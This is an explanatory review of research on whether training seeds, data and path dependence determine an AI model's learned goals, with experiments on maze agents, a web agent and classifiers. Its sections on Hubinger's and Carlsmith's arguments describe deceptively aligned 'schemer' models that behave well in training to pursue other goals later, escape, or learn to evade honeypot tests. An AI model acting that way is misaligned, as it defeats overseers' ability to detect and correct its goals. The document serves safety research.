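They began with 12 objects, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes, and trained one agent to reach each. They then made copies of each agent and trained every copy to reach one of eight red or black objects. This produced 96 agents trained in two stages, which brought the total to 108 with the original 12. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. An agent received 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.1 points for each step that did not reach it. Brown and Young later added 190 agents whose training included distractors, objects that brought no reward, for a total of 298.

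Some of the objects in the 276 tests had a colour or shape that had never belonged to a goal. The 89.73% accuracy of the rankings is based on nearly all 298 agents but excludes cases where an agent's rates of choosing the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

#### Early goals persist

An agent's first training objective can still affect its preferences after training on a second. One agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither.

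When two successive goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and limited how much it learned about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more and crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Its preference for red already led it to the red cross, so it had less to gain from learning about the shape.

The order of the stages therefore mattered when the goals shared a feature. For example, agents that met crosses in the second stage often valued them much less than agents that met them in the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the two goals shared no features. They also found that agents trained on a wider range of features later pursued more kinds of object.

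#### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers w, one for each colour and shape. A list of ones and zeros, φ, records an object's features. The object's value is v = φ·Sw, where the matrix S sets how quickly an agent learns about each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others. If the agent can reach A, B or neither, the predicted probability that it reaches A is

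$$P(A)=\frac{e^{v_A}}{1+e^{v_A}+e^{v_B}} .$$

The method simulates each stage of training by adjusting w until the goal has a value of 1/τ. The number τ allows for agents that pursue their goals imperfectly. Without distractors, the result is approximately

$$w'=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\mathsf T}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\mathsf T}\phi .$$

The numerator is how far the goal's value falls short of 1/τ before the stage begins. Training makes up this shortfall by moving w in the direction S^⊤φ, which depends on the goal's features. This update is a projection, because it moves w to the nearest point where the goal's value reaches 1/τ.

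A simplified case shows how the formula produces the patterns in the agents' behaviour. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, training on one feature does not affect the others, and each goal must reach a value of 1. If all features start at zero, training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 0.5 each. A red cross then already has a value of 0.5, so a second stage of training on the red cross adds only 0.25 each to red and cross.

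| Training history | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The value of diamond survives the second stage, red grows stronger when both goals are red, and a cross gains less value when red came first. The linear model with two features works the same way, except that its starting weights come from the seed, while here they come from the first stage of training. In both cases the current objective fixes only the total weight, and the starting weights determine each feature's share.

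Real agents learned some features faster than others. In the fitted version of S, crosses were by far the most salient feature. Starting from zero, training on a red cross would give about two thirds of the goal's value to its shape, while training on a red diamond would give slightly more than half to its colour. Consistent with this, the agent trained on the red cross preferred crosses to red objects, and the one trained on the red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.

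#### How well the method predicts

The table compares several ways to predict the choices of all 298 agents. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies.

| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
| None (equal probabilities) | 0.368 |
| Last stage of training only | 0.204 |
| All stages, but not their order | 0.153 |
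| All stages in order | 0.151 |
| Each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The last row shows the lowest error possible if every agent ranks the objects consistently, and reaching it takes 7,152 fitted numbers. The full method uses 57 numbers, shared by all the agents, and closes about 79% of the gap between equal probabilities and that limit. It did nearly as well on training histories left out of the fitting, with an error of 0.153. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the agents with two stages much better than equal probabilities did (an error of 0.185 compared with 0.378).

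An agent's earlier training matters, because ignoring it raises the error from 0.151 to 0.204. Ignoring only the order of the stages barely changes the error, so across the whole set of agents, order explains little beyond which goals they trained on. Order can still change the preferences of particular agents, and this method may not capture all of its effects.

#### One seed for each history

The experiment used only one seed per training history, so it can't separate the effect of a history from the effect of the seed. The general patterns are more reliable than comparisons between individual agents, because random variation tends to cancel in averages over many histories. Brown and Young argue that symmetries among their histories serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. For instance, red and blue each occupy one colour channel, so swapping them should make little difference.

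The accuracy of the predictions limits how much chance could matter. If seeds are independent of training histories, a method that uses only the histories cannot predict the seeds' effects. The method's predictions explained about 70% of the variance in how highly the agents valued the 24 objects, after subtracting each agent's average. Seeds, noise in the tests and flaws in the method must together account for the remaining 30%.

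The 70% may overstate how much the developer's choices explain, because some of it could come from preferences that most of the agents would share whichever history the developer chose. If so, seeds could account for more than 30% of the differences between agents.

Training a second seed for each of the 108 histories would answer this question much better. Half the average squared difference between agents with the same history estimates the variance due to chance. With 108 pairs, the standard error would be about 14% of the estimate if the differences roughly follow a bell curve. Two seeds for each of many histories would therefore be more useful here than dozens of seeds for each of a few.

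### Separating the data from the seed

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* describes an experiment that did repeat its runs, using an agent with 35 billion weights that operates websites from screenshots. The original agent made characteristic mistakes, such as sometimes placing the right order on a copy of the marketplace Fiverr and then placing another. The researchers fine-tuned it to take the correct action at such points, then measured how often it did so on new screens. This tests a learned response rather than a choice between conflicting goals.

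The table shows shares of the variance, calculated from the standard deviations reported for three tasks, each with eight seeds on three batches of training data.

| Source of variation | Stopping after an order | Clicking a form field | Clicking a search filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of training data | 16% | 21% | 48% |
| Training seed | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Residual | 53% | 35% | 34% |
| Screens used in the test | 23% | 35% | 7% |

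Testing the same model twice on the same screens gave the same result, so repeated testing added no variation. The choice of batch mattered most for the search filter, the hardest of the three tasks.

The small figures for the seed can understate the role of chance, because they cover only effects that a seed has with every batch, as when one seed does well on all three. Each combination of batch and seed was run only once, so the residual includes the effects of a seed suiting one batch but not another, along with variation that no seed controls. Yang and Park found the same kind of dependence between starting weights and data order. For a developer who has already fixed the data, the seed and the residual together represent chance, and they make up between 44% and 60% of the variance in these tasks. Retraining one identical configuration on the search-filter task changed its success rate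 from 0.05 to 0.86.

The figures for the data are uncertain because there were only three batches per task. With three values from a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate.

The batch, too, could arguably count as either chance or the developer's choice. The examples came from the agent's own attempts at the tasks, so their content was partly random. But the researchers think batches differed mainly in how many useful corrections they contained. A developer could count these before training and collect more if necessary, whereas the effect of a seed is unknown until the run is over.

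*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared average refusal rates across 150 small safety-trained language models. It attributed 49% of the variance to the choice of pretraining data (interval 12% to 70%), 32% to the pretraining run (16% to 59%) and 19% to the post-training seed (11% to 37%). The intervals overlap, so the order of the three is uncertain.

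#### When the training signal settles the outcome

The web agent also provides a case in which the developer's choice fully explained the learned goal. Its training on the Fiverr task combined two signals: a reward that discouraged actions after the order was complete, and imitation of a second model, which recognised that the task was finished and gave the command to stop. The researchers trained the agent with each signal alone, using three seeds and otherwise matched settings.

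With the reward alone, the agent never gave the stop command on any of the 34 test screens with any seed. With imitation alone, it gave the command on every screen with all three seeds. Results did not vary within either condition, so the choice of signal accounts for 100% of the variance.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the actions an agent tries, and before training this agent had not tried to stop at any of the 15 points in its training record. The agent learned from the reward to avoid the harmful click, but it scrolled or clicked elsewhere instead of stopping. Imitation training taught it to stop directly. However, the test included only screens where stopping was correct, and with few training examples, combining imitation with reinforcement learning also made the agent stop before finishing some tasks.

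## Do theories of training imply that goals are a matter of luck?

Researchers use theories of training to predict whether different runs should end up with the same goal. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger described two opposite possibilities in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). Under high path dependence, what a model learns early affects what it can learn later, so similar runs can end with different goals. Under low path dependence, similar runs converge on the solution the inductive bias favours, regardless of what they learn early.

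Hubinger cited McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT as evidence for high path dependence, along with reinforcement learning, where the same setup can succeed on one run and fail on the next. His evidence for low path dependence was grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic goes a long time without finding a general method and then settles on an exact one. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both plausible, along with anything in between.

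Grokking is better evidence about skills than about goals. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, so all runs that learn to solve new problems must give the same answers. But when a maze contains a red line and a yellow gem, the training objective doesn't determine which one the agent should go to.

### What path dependence includes

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process and its dynamics. It distinguishes eight properties, and the table pairs each with a related result from the experiments described earlier.

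| Property | Question | Related result |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs | Do different seeds give different models? | Maze agents with different seeds sought different objects |
| Sensitivity to the setup | Do changes in procedure matter? | Episode length affected whether agents gathered useless shields |
| Distinct clusters | Do models fall into a few types? | Stable grammar models followed one of two rules, but BERT copies varied continuously |
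| Stability of clusters | Does a model keep its type? | Some grammar models swung between high and low scores throughout training |
| Predictive power midway | Does a partly trained model reveal the final one? | The ranking of the city models was largely set before pretraining ended |
| Early interventions | Can early changes redirect a run? | Changing one weight separated two image classifiers at the start of training |
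| Survival of circuits | Do components learned early remain? | Some parenthesis models apparently kept an early shortcut |
| Closed-form bias | Can we tell which finished model is likelier without tracing its training? | Ignoring the order of goals barely worsened predictions of maze agents' choices |

Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that these properties go together but haven't proved it. They also ask whether models that are more consistent over time are less consistent between runs. A model might settle early into a type that depends on its seed, or reorganise late into a form that all runs share. Qin and colleagues' unstable grammar models kept changing during training and also differed between seeds, so they fit neither description. Path dependence is therefore unlikely to be a single scale.

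If path dependence is high, a developer can test a model's goal midway through training and have some confidence that it will last, but another laboratory that copies the procedure with small changes might get a different goal. If path dependence is low, the other laboratory should get much the same result, but the model could reorganise late in training and make the midway test worthless.

One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post offers as evidence for low path dependence that language models of many sizes suddenly form certain pattern-copying components at about the same point in training. Another cites "ossification", in which pretraining makes a model harder to adapt, as evidence for high path dependence. A third argues that path dependence probably varies between training methods, so developers could influence it. Kwok and colleagues' results support this, since adjusting the training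 setup made their networks less sensitive to early changes.

### Deceptive alignment under each theory

Hubinger's main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. Such a model behaves the same during training as one with the goal its developer intended, so the training objective can't favour either one, and which of them training produces must depend on the inductive bias.

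Hubinger assumes that training is demanding enough for any successful model to understand exactly what the developer wants. Such a model could have the intended goal built in, or it could have a "pointer", a disposition to find out what the developer wants and do it. It could also be deceptive, with an unrelated long-term goal that gives it a reason to cooperate for now.

Under high path dependence, the outcome depends on which kind of model training can reach most easily: one with exactly the intended goal, one with a pointer to that goal, or a deceptive one. A model starts with rough stand-in goals, such as heading right to find the coin. Turning them into exactly the intended goal takes many steps, with smaller and smaller gains, and the model would have to finish before it understood the training process. A pointer avoids this problem but may point to the wrong thing, as when a duckling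 follows a human because a human is the first thing it sees. To make the model deceptive, training only has to extend a stand-in goal into the distant future. The model can then work out that it should cooperate, which improves its score at once.

Once this happens, the content of the goal no longer affects the score, so gradient descent puts little pressure on it to change. The model keeps whichever stand-in goal it had at the time. If Hubinger is right, chance might have little effect on whether a run produces a deceptive model but a large effect on which goal that model has.

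Under low path dependence, only the finished model matters. Hubinger considers its simplicity (how little information its weights must specify) and its speed (how little computation it needs). A deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal, while a built-in copy of the developer's goal needs more information as that goal becomes more complex. The deceptive model is slower because it has to reason its way from its own goal to good behaviour. Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more. As evidence, he cites translation models that were just large enough to fit their training data and generalised worse than smaller or larger ones.

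He therefore expects deception in both cases, though he calls his account a simplified story. The account assumes that models have goals that training can change separately from their abilities, and it relies on informal judgements about which changes are easy. The maze agents could not reason about their own training, so they do not test the account.

Hubinger measures the difficulty in bits, where each bit doubles the odds against getting an aligned model, one that wants what its developer intended. If the odds are 2^b to 1 and each run is an independent draw, the number of runs needed for an even chance of at least one aligned model is about

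$$n\approx 2^{b}\ln 2 .$$

Ten bits would require about 710 runs, and 10,000 bits would require more runs than anyone could carry out. Repeating the training would not help if every seed gave the same deceptive model. Even if one of the 710 models were aligned, the developer would have to identify it among models that had behaved identically in training.

### Training as a random draw

The main experimental case for low path dependence comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent that uses a few examples at a time. They compared it with a method that has no training path: draw weights at random, keep the draw if the network happens to fit all the training data, and repeat. If P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, this method returns f with probability

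$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{\sum_{f'\text{ fits }S}P(f')},$$

where S is the training data. A function that many settings of the weights produce takes up a large volume of weight space and has a high probability.

Nobody could carry out this procedure directly because almost every draw would fail, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the probabilities with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that matches infinitely wide networks. They also trained a real network a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. They identified each function by its answers on 100 test images, which allows about 10^30 possible functions.

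The two methods largely agreed. Under each, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability, and the two probabilities for each of these functions were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The 913 functions that appeared under both methods covered 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. The two methods' probabilities were also correlated for other kinds of network, for film reviews and for several variants of SGD.

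According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), this match would be exact if the noise from using a few examples at a time were constant, equal in all directions and of the right strength. Real training noise differs between directions, so the match is approximate. Mingard and colleagues also found that the developer's settings had some influence. With one variant of SGD, raising the number of examples per step from 32 to 512 increased average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

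#### Sampling does not mean convergence

Hubinger treats this result as evidence that runs converge, but a random draw can have many outcomes. If goal g has probability P(g), two independent runs share a goal with probability

$$\sum_g P(g)^2 .$$

If one goal has 99% of the probability, two runs will agree about 98% of the time. If two goals have 50% each, the runs will agree only half the time, even though the path of training has no influence on the probabilities.

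The linear model with two features is an exact example. Its weights must satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1, and gradient descent preserves the difference w₁ − w₂. Suppose the seed draws both starting weights from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The sum and difference of two such draws are independent, so keeping only the draws that add up to 1 does not change the distribution of the difference. Under both methods it is

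$$w_1-w_2\sim\mathcal N(0,\,2\sigma^2).$$

Gradient descent therefore samples perfectly in this model, and half of the seeds produce a trained model that picks the gem. So large differences between seeds don't count against the sampling theory, and a good match between the methods isn't evidence that seeds agree.

The methods can also differ greatly on rare outcomes, even when they favour the same goal. In the squared model with yellow twice as salient and starting values drawn with a standard deviation of 0.02, fewer than 2 in 100 gradient-descent runs pick the line. Picking the line requires larger weights than picking the gem, so the probability with random draws is less than 1 in 10^100, and only gradient descent would produce a line seeker in practice.

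#### How far the measurements apply to goals

Mingard and colleagues could compare the methods only for common functions, since the rest almost never appear in a million runs. Each task had two possible answers, the test sets had at most 100 examples, and the networks were wide. The two methods matched much less closely when the researchers replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The functions that both methods found then covered 99.3% of the random draws but only 24.3% of the training runs.

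They suggest that the match depends on a strong bias towards a few functions, which the random labels weakened. This makes the theory hard to apply to goals, since chance seems to matter most when no goal has a strong advantage. Their test images also came from the same source as the training images, while candidate goals lead to different behaviour mainly in unfamiliar situations. No one has measured the volume of weights that corresponds to seeking lines or seeking gems in the maze experiments.

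### Counting the possible goals

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith discusses an argument for expecting training to produce deceptively aligned models, which he calls schemers. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to behave well in training, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well. More possible models are therefore schemers, so we should expect training to produce one unless something favours the alternatives. Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version, in which the possibility deserves substantial weight just because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer.

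Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. The number of functions that fit those problems has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of them give wrong answers on other problems. Yet networks learn to add new numbers. Networks can also reach bad solutions, since other researchers deliberately trained some to fit their training data but do no better than chance on new data.

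Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of solutions does not determine their probability. Treating every goal as equally likely relies on the principle of indifference, which gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random within the circle.

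The same problem arises with goals. Suppose there are N unintended goals, and each is r times as likely as the intended goal. The intended goal then has probability

$$P(\text{intended})=\frac{1}{1+Nr}.$$

With a million unintended goals, the probability of the intended goal is about one in a million if all goals are equally likely. If each unintended goal takes 30 more bits to specify than the intended one, and every bit halves a goal's probability, the intended goal has a probability of 99.9%. If each takes 10 fewer bits, the probability falls to about one in a billion. The number of unintended goals therefore tells us very little about the probability of the intended one without an estimate of r, the probability of each unintended goal relative to the intended goal.

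#### Answers to the reply

Hubinger and other defenders of the counting argument respond that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the weights instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to more settings than complicated ones, so counting settings predicts that networks will generalise, which fits Mingard and colleagues' results. One commenter on the essay argues that counting done properly is equivalent to favouring simplicity, because a simple description leaves more bits free to vary. If so, a scheming model with a very simple goal might still be likely.

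Belrose and Pope consider the simplicity argument separately and reject it. They say that "simple" is ambiguous and that the known inductive biases count against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly when it spotted a chance to escape.

They also question whether models have separate, countable goals. In their view, models learn many context-dependent habits, and a goal is a human summary of the resulting behaviour. This view is close to the behavioural definition of a learned goal, but that definition still allows a model to learn the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent generalised competently when it ran past the coin, so evidence that networks generalise well does not show that they generalise towards the intended goal.

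The reply therefore refutes the strict argument but does not show how likely an unintended goal is. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Justifying such a low estimate requires evidence about what training favours, and the failure of an argument for scheming does not provide it.

A commenter on the 2026 post argues that almost any reasonable way of dividing up the possibilities leaves friendly goals with a tiny share. The post's author replies that perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet evolution has often produced legs. Similarly, a selection process could make a rare kind of goal common, and nobody knows how hard it is to design such a process.

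### Uncertainty about a goal and differences between runs

The counting argument concerns what someone should expect before training, while experiments with seeds measure how much runs differ. Let q be the share of seeds that lead to the intended goal. If we don't know q, our probability p that a run will learn the intended goal is the average of q over the values we consider possible. The law of total variance then gives

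$$p(1-p)=\mathbb E\bigl[q(1-q)\bigr]+\operatorname{Var}(q).$$

The expected variance between runs is E[q(1 − q)], and Var(q) measures our uncertainty about what the training method favours. The table shows three states of belief with the same overall probability, p = 50%.

| Belief about q | Expected variance between runs | Uncertainty about q | Chance of the intended goal after one run that learned it |
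|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one half | 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Any value from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.17 | 0.08 | 67% |

A developer who knows only that a model has a 50% chance of ending up with each of two goals can't tell whether every seed gives the same goal or half of the seeds lead to each. If every seed gives the same goal, luck plays no part. We may not know what the goal will be before the first run, but once we have reliably tested one model, we know what the others will pursue. If the seeds are evenly split, testing one model doesn't help us predict the next one's goal, but a developer who dislikes the result can train again.

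The versions of the counting argument also differ in this way. If 1,000 goals were all equally likely on every run, ten runs would produce ten different goals about 96% of the time. Most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's first 100 maze agents instead shared a strong preference for the yellow gem over the red line. The hazy version does not imply that goals will vary between runs, since it allows every run to share one unintended goal.

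### Can anyone predict what a trained model will want?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody can reliably predict what an AI will want by looking at what its training rewarded. They compare training to natural selection. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of their argument, summarises their central thesis as the claim that AIs trained with methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The critique objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not state their premises clearly or offer a theory that data could refute.

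One reason the book's online supplement gives is that there are many ways to perform well in training. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that this reasoning would also rule out much of what deep learning already does, such as assistants following instructions in languages that their instruction training did not cover. The commenter adds that placing the coin randomly in a small share of CoinRun levels largely corrected the agents' behaviour, although countless strange goals would also have fit those levels. Another commenter answers that unwanted ways of generalising far outweigh the wanted ones under any plausible weighting.

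The claim that wants are unpredictable is easier to test than the claim that they will be fatal. Researchers could write down which goal they expect from a given objective and data set, then train several models and check. Brown and Young's method predicted the preferences of maze agents whose training histories it had not used, so preferences were at least partly predictable from training in that setting. But they first had to fit the method to many similar agents, and a developer training a new and more capable kind of model would have no similar models to fit it to.

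### What repeated runs would show

| Position | Expected result of repeated runs |
|---|---|
| High path dependence | Different seeds often lead to different goals, and tests midway through a run predict its final goal |
| Low path dependence | Seeds and similar training methods lead to the same goal, even if models change late in training |
| Gradient descent as sampling | Each goal appears about as often as its volume of weights implies, so there may be one common goal or several |
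| Strict counting argument | Nearly all runs have unintended goals, and few runs share the same one |
| Hazy counting argument | Many runs may have unintended goals, which could be the same or different |
| Belrose and Pope | Runs behave much as their training data illustrate, and scheming is absent or very rare |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Goals differ from the intended one in ways that nobody predicted, whether or not the runs agree |

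Comparing models trained with different seeds would alone be a fairly direct test of whether path dependence is high or low. To test the sampling theory, researchers would also need an estimate of each goal's volume. To test the claims about unintended goals, they would need to know which goal each model had. They could not infer this from agreement between runs, because 100 models that all behaved well might all be aligned or all be deceptive.

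Hubinger suggests "honeypots", situations in which a model wrongly believes that it can misbehave safely. He expects these to expose some early deceptive models but to stop working once models can recognise them. He also warns against simply retraining a model that fails such a test, because it may keep the same goal and become more cautious about when to misbehave.

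## When are differences between runs too small to give developers a real choice?

Design freedom is the range of learned goals that a developer can knowingly bring about. Developers get some of this freedom by choosing the reward and the data. They can get more from differences between runs if they train several models, find out what each one pursues, and keep the one with the goal they want. Unpredictability alone does not add to this freedom, because a developer who trains one agent and never tests its preference has not chosen its goal.

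Differences between runs give a developer a choice only if five conditions hold:

1. The runs differ in their goals, and not only in how they happened to score on a test.
2. The difference is large compared with what a change of training objective would achieve.
3. The developer can detect the difference before deployment.
4. The difference survives any later training.
5. The developer can afford enough runs to find the wanted goal.

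Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, distinguish arbitrary decisions, which people make without thought or without noticing they had a choice, from random ones, which they deliberately leave to chance. A developer who leaves the seed at its default value decides arbitrarily. Picking the seed by lottery would make the decision random, but the developer still wouldn't be choosing the model's goal.

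### Lucky seeds that are no better

Some differences between runs appear only on the test set used to compare them. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan trained 60,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the same settings and different seeds. After 64 epochs, they averaged 94.42% accuracy on the test images, and the best and worst were 1.4 percentage points apart. A developer might want to keep one of the seeds that scored above 95%.

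To find out whether these seeds had produced better models, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The models that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. The best model on the first half was not above average on the second.

The reason is that the models' errors were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the models classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two events were independent, 21.97% of the models would get both right, and 21.83% did. A test score then behaves like a count of coin flips, which varies even among equally good models. If e_i is the share of runs that get image i wrong and n is the number of images, the variance of the models' real accuracy is approximately

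$$\hat\sigma^2_{\rm real}=\frac{n}{n-1}\Bigl(\operatorname{Var}(\text{test score})-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i(1-e_i)\Bigr).$$

The sum is the variance that independent errors would produce, and the rest of the variance in test scores reflects real differences between runs. Reliability is this real variance divided by the total variance of the test scores. The table applies this calculation to classifiers with short and long training and to two sizes of BERT, which Jordan fine-tuned 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

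| Models | Spread of test scores (standard deviation) | Estimated real spread | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 0.52 points | 0.86 |
| Image classifier, 64 epochs | 0.149 points | 0.033 points | 0.05 |
| BERT-Base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 0.07 |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 0.86 |

A developer who retrained BERT-Large several times and kept the best model would get a better model, but doing the same with BERT-Base would mostly select a lucky score. Longer training removed nearly all of the real variation between image classifiers, but it cannot remove the noise from having a limited number of test images. This may be why Summers and Dinneen found that test scores varied about equally whether they trained for 50 epochs or 2,000.

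For tests with two possible answers per question, Jordan derived a formula for the noise that comes from testing on a limited number of questions. If a share e of the answers to n questions are wrong, the variance from this noise is about e/(2n). On a test of 1,000 questions with 10% errors, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, so two equally good models will typically differ by about a point. The formula assumes that the share of runs choosing an answer matches how often that answer is right, which is roughly true on ordinary test data.

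Real differences between runs can also be differences in competence rather than goals. *Below the Noise Floor* (Sumit, Haque and Sadeque, 2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model to pick the right software function for a healthcare request, partly by imitating a larger model. With one training method, five seeds scored between 31.5% and 82.0%. With another, one seed of three scored 0.9% because the model usually stopped before naming a function. Testing would let a developer discard such broken models, but not choose between goals.

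### Why goals may vary more than accuracy

Jordan's result holds only when the test data resemble the training data. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the real spread in accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object, and Jordan does not know why.

One possible explanation is that errors on unfamiliar cases occur together. Let v be the average variance of a model's result on a single test case across runs, and let c be the average covariance between the results on two cases. The variance of the models' average results is

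$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{v}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,c .$$

A longer test shrinks the first term but not the second. On familiar cases, training pushes all models towards the right answers, so the remaining errors are scattered and c is near zero. On unfamiliar cases, one difference between two models, such as how much they rely on colour, can change many answers at once.

Suppose each maze agent chooses between a line and a gem in 1,000 mazes. If every agent chooses at random each time, v is 0.25, c is zero, and the agents' preferences have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. If half of the agents always choose the line and half always choose the gem, v is still 0.25, but c rises to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 50 points. A developer could tell the two cases apart by applying Jordan's formula to mazes instead of images.

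### Where retraining already gives developers a choice

Model multiplicity occurs when models are equally accurate but differ in their individual predictions or internal workings. Black and colleagues describe two credit-scoring models that made the same prediction for every applicant in the data, yet explanations of one were based on gender and explanations of the other on income and tax payments. They argue that a developer who selects models by accuracy alone is unlikely to get the fairest one, and that developers can pursue fairness without giving up accuracy.

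Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much choice retraining gives developers. They trained about 4 million simple models on public credit, employment and mortgage data, and recorded each model's accuracy and the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The gap often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models of the same type, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%.

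They also worked out when a developer should stop. Let U_t be the gap in the best model found after t runs, b the value of reducing the gap by one unit and c the cost of another run. Further search is no longer worthwhile when

$$b\,\mathbb E[U_t-U_{t+1}]\le c .$$

The developer does not know this expected improvement, so Hays and colleagues calculate an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. The limit is the highest plausible chance that the next model will beat the current best, multiplied by the largest improvement to expect if it does. In their tests, following the rule generally meant training tens of models more than necessary, and even more for some kinds of data. After about 60 models, each new one improved the best result by only hundredths of a percent.

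Some of this variety came from the data rather than the seed, because the models trained on different subsets of 3,000-record samples. Hays and colleagues expect larger datasets to make the models more alike.

Lending models meet the five conditions unusually well. A developer can measure the gap directly from a model's decisions on people like those it will later evaluate. The models take little compute to train and don't need a later stage of training. None of this is true of a language model that might behave differently in situations its developer has never tested.

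Developers and outsiders can disagree about which models count as equally good. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes an independent review of Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess loans. The reviewer found that Upstart's model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones. It then tried every combination of the model's inputs, adjusted other settings and found several models with smaller gaps whose performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the original's. Upstart replied that switching models would reduce accuracy too much, and the review ended without agreement.

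The Upstart search varied design decisions instead of seeds, which can produce a wider range of models. It was also limited by accuracy, since a lending model with few errors has little room to treat groups differently without becoming less accurate. That limit need not apply to goals, because two maze agents can both be perfect in training and still seek different objects afterwards.

### How much the best of several runs gains

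Suppose a trait such as caution follows a bell curve across runs, with standard deviation σ. A developer who trains N models and keeps the most cautious can expect a gain of a_N σ over a single run. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for a_N that works for any N from 2 to 100 million:

$$a_N\approx(0.2069\,\ln\ln N+0.942)^4 .$$

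The factor grows slowly with the number of runs. It is 0.56 for two runs, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. A million runs would raise it only to about 4.9. The eleventh run adds about 0.05 standard deviations on average, and the hundred-and-first adds less than 0.004.

These figures assume a perfect test. With a noisy test, the model that scores highest is partly lucky, and on average only a share ρ of its lead is real, where ρ is the reliability. But noise also spreads the measured scores more widely than the trait itself, by a factor of 1/√ρ. Together, these effects give a real gain of

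$$a_N\,\sqrt{\rho}\;\sigma .$$

| Runs | Perfect test | Reliability 0.25 | Reliability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.56 |

Picking the best of 100 runs with a test whose reliability is 0.05 gains no more than picking the better of two runs with a perfect test. Measured accuracy had about this reliability for Jordan's fully trained image classifiers. The best of 100 such classifiers would appear to be 0.37 percentage points more accurate than average, but its real advantage would be about 0.02 points.

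Improving the test is often cheaper than adding runs. If each question adds its own independent noise, a test k times as long has a reliability of

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

With ten runs and a reliability of 0.25, making the test six times as long would raise the gain from 0.77 to 1.26 standard deviations. Training 100 models and keeping the original test would give about the same gain. A longer test does not help, however, if it measures the wrong trait.

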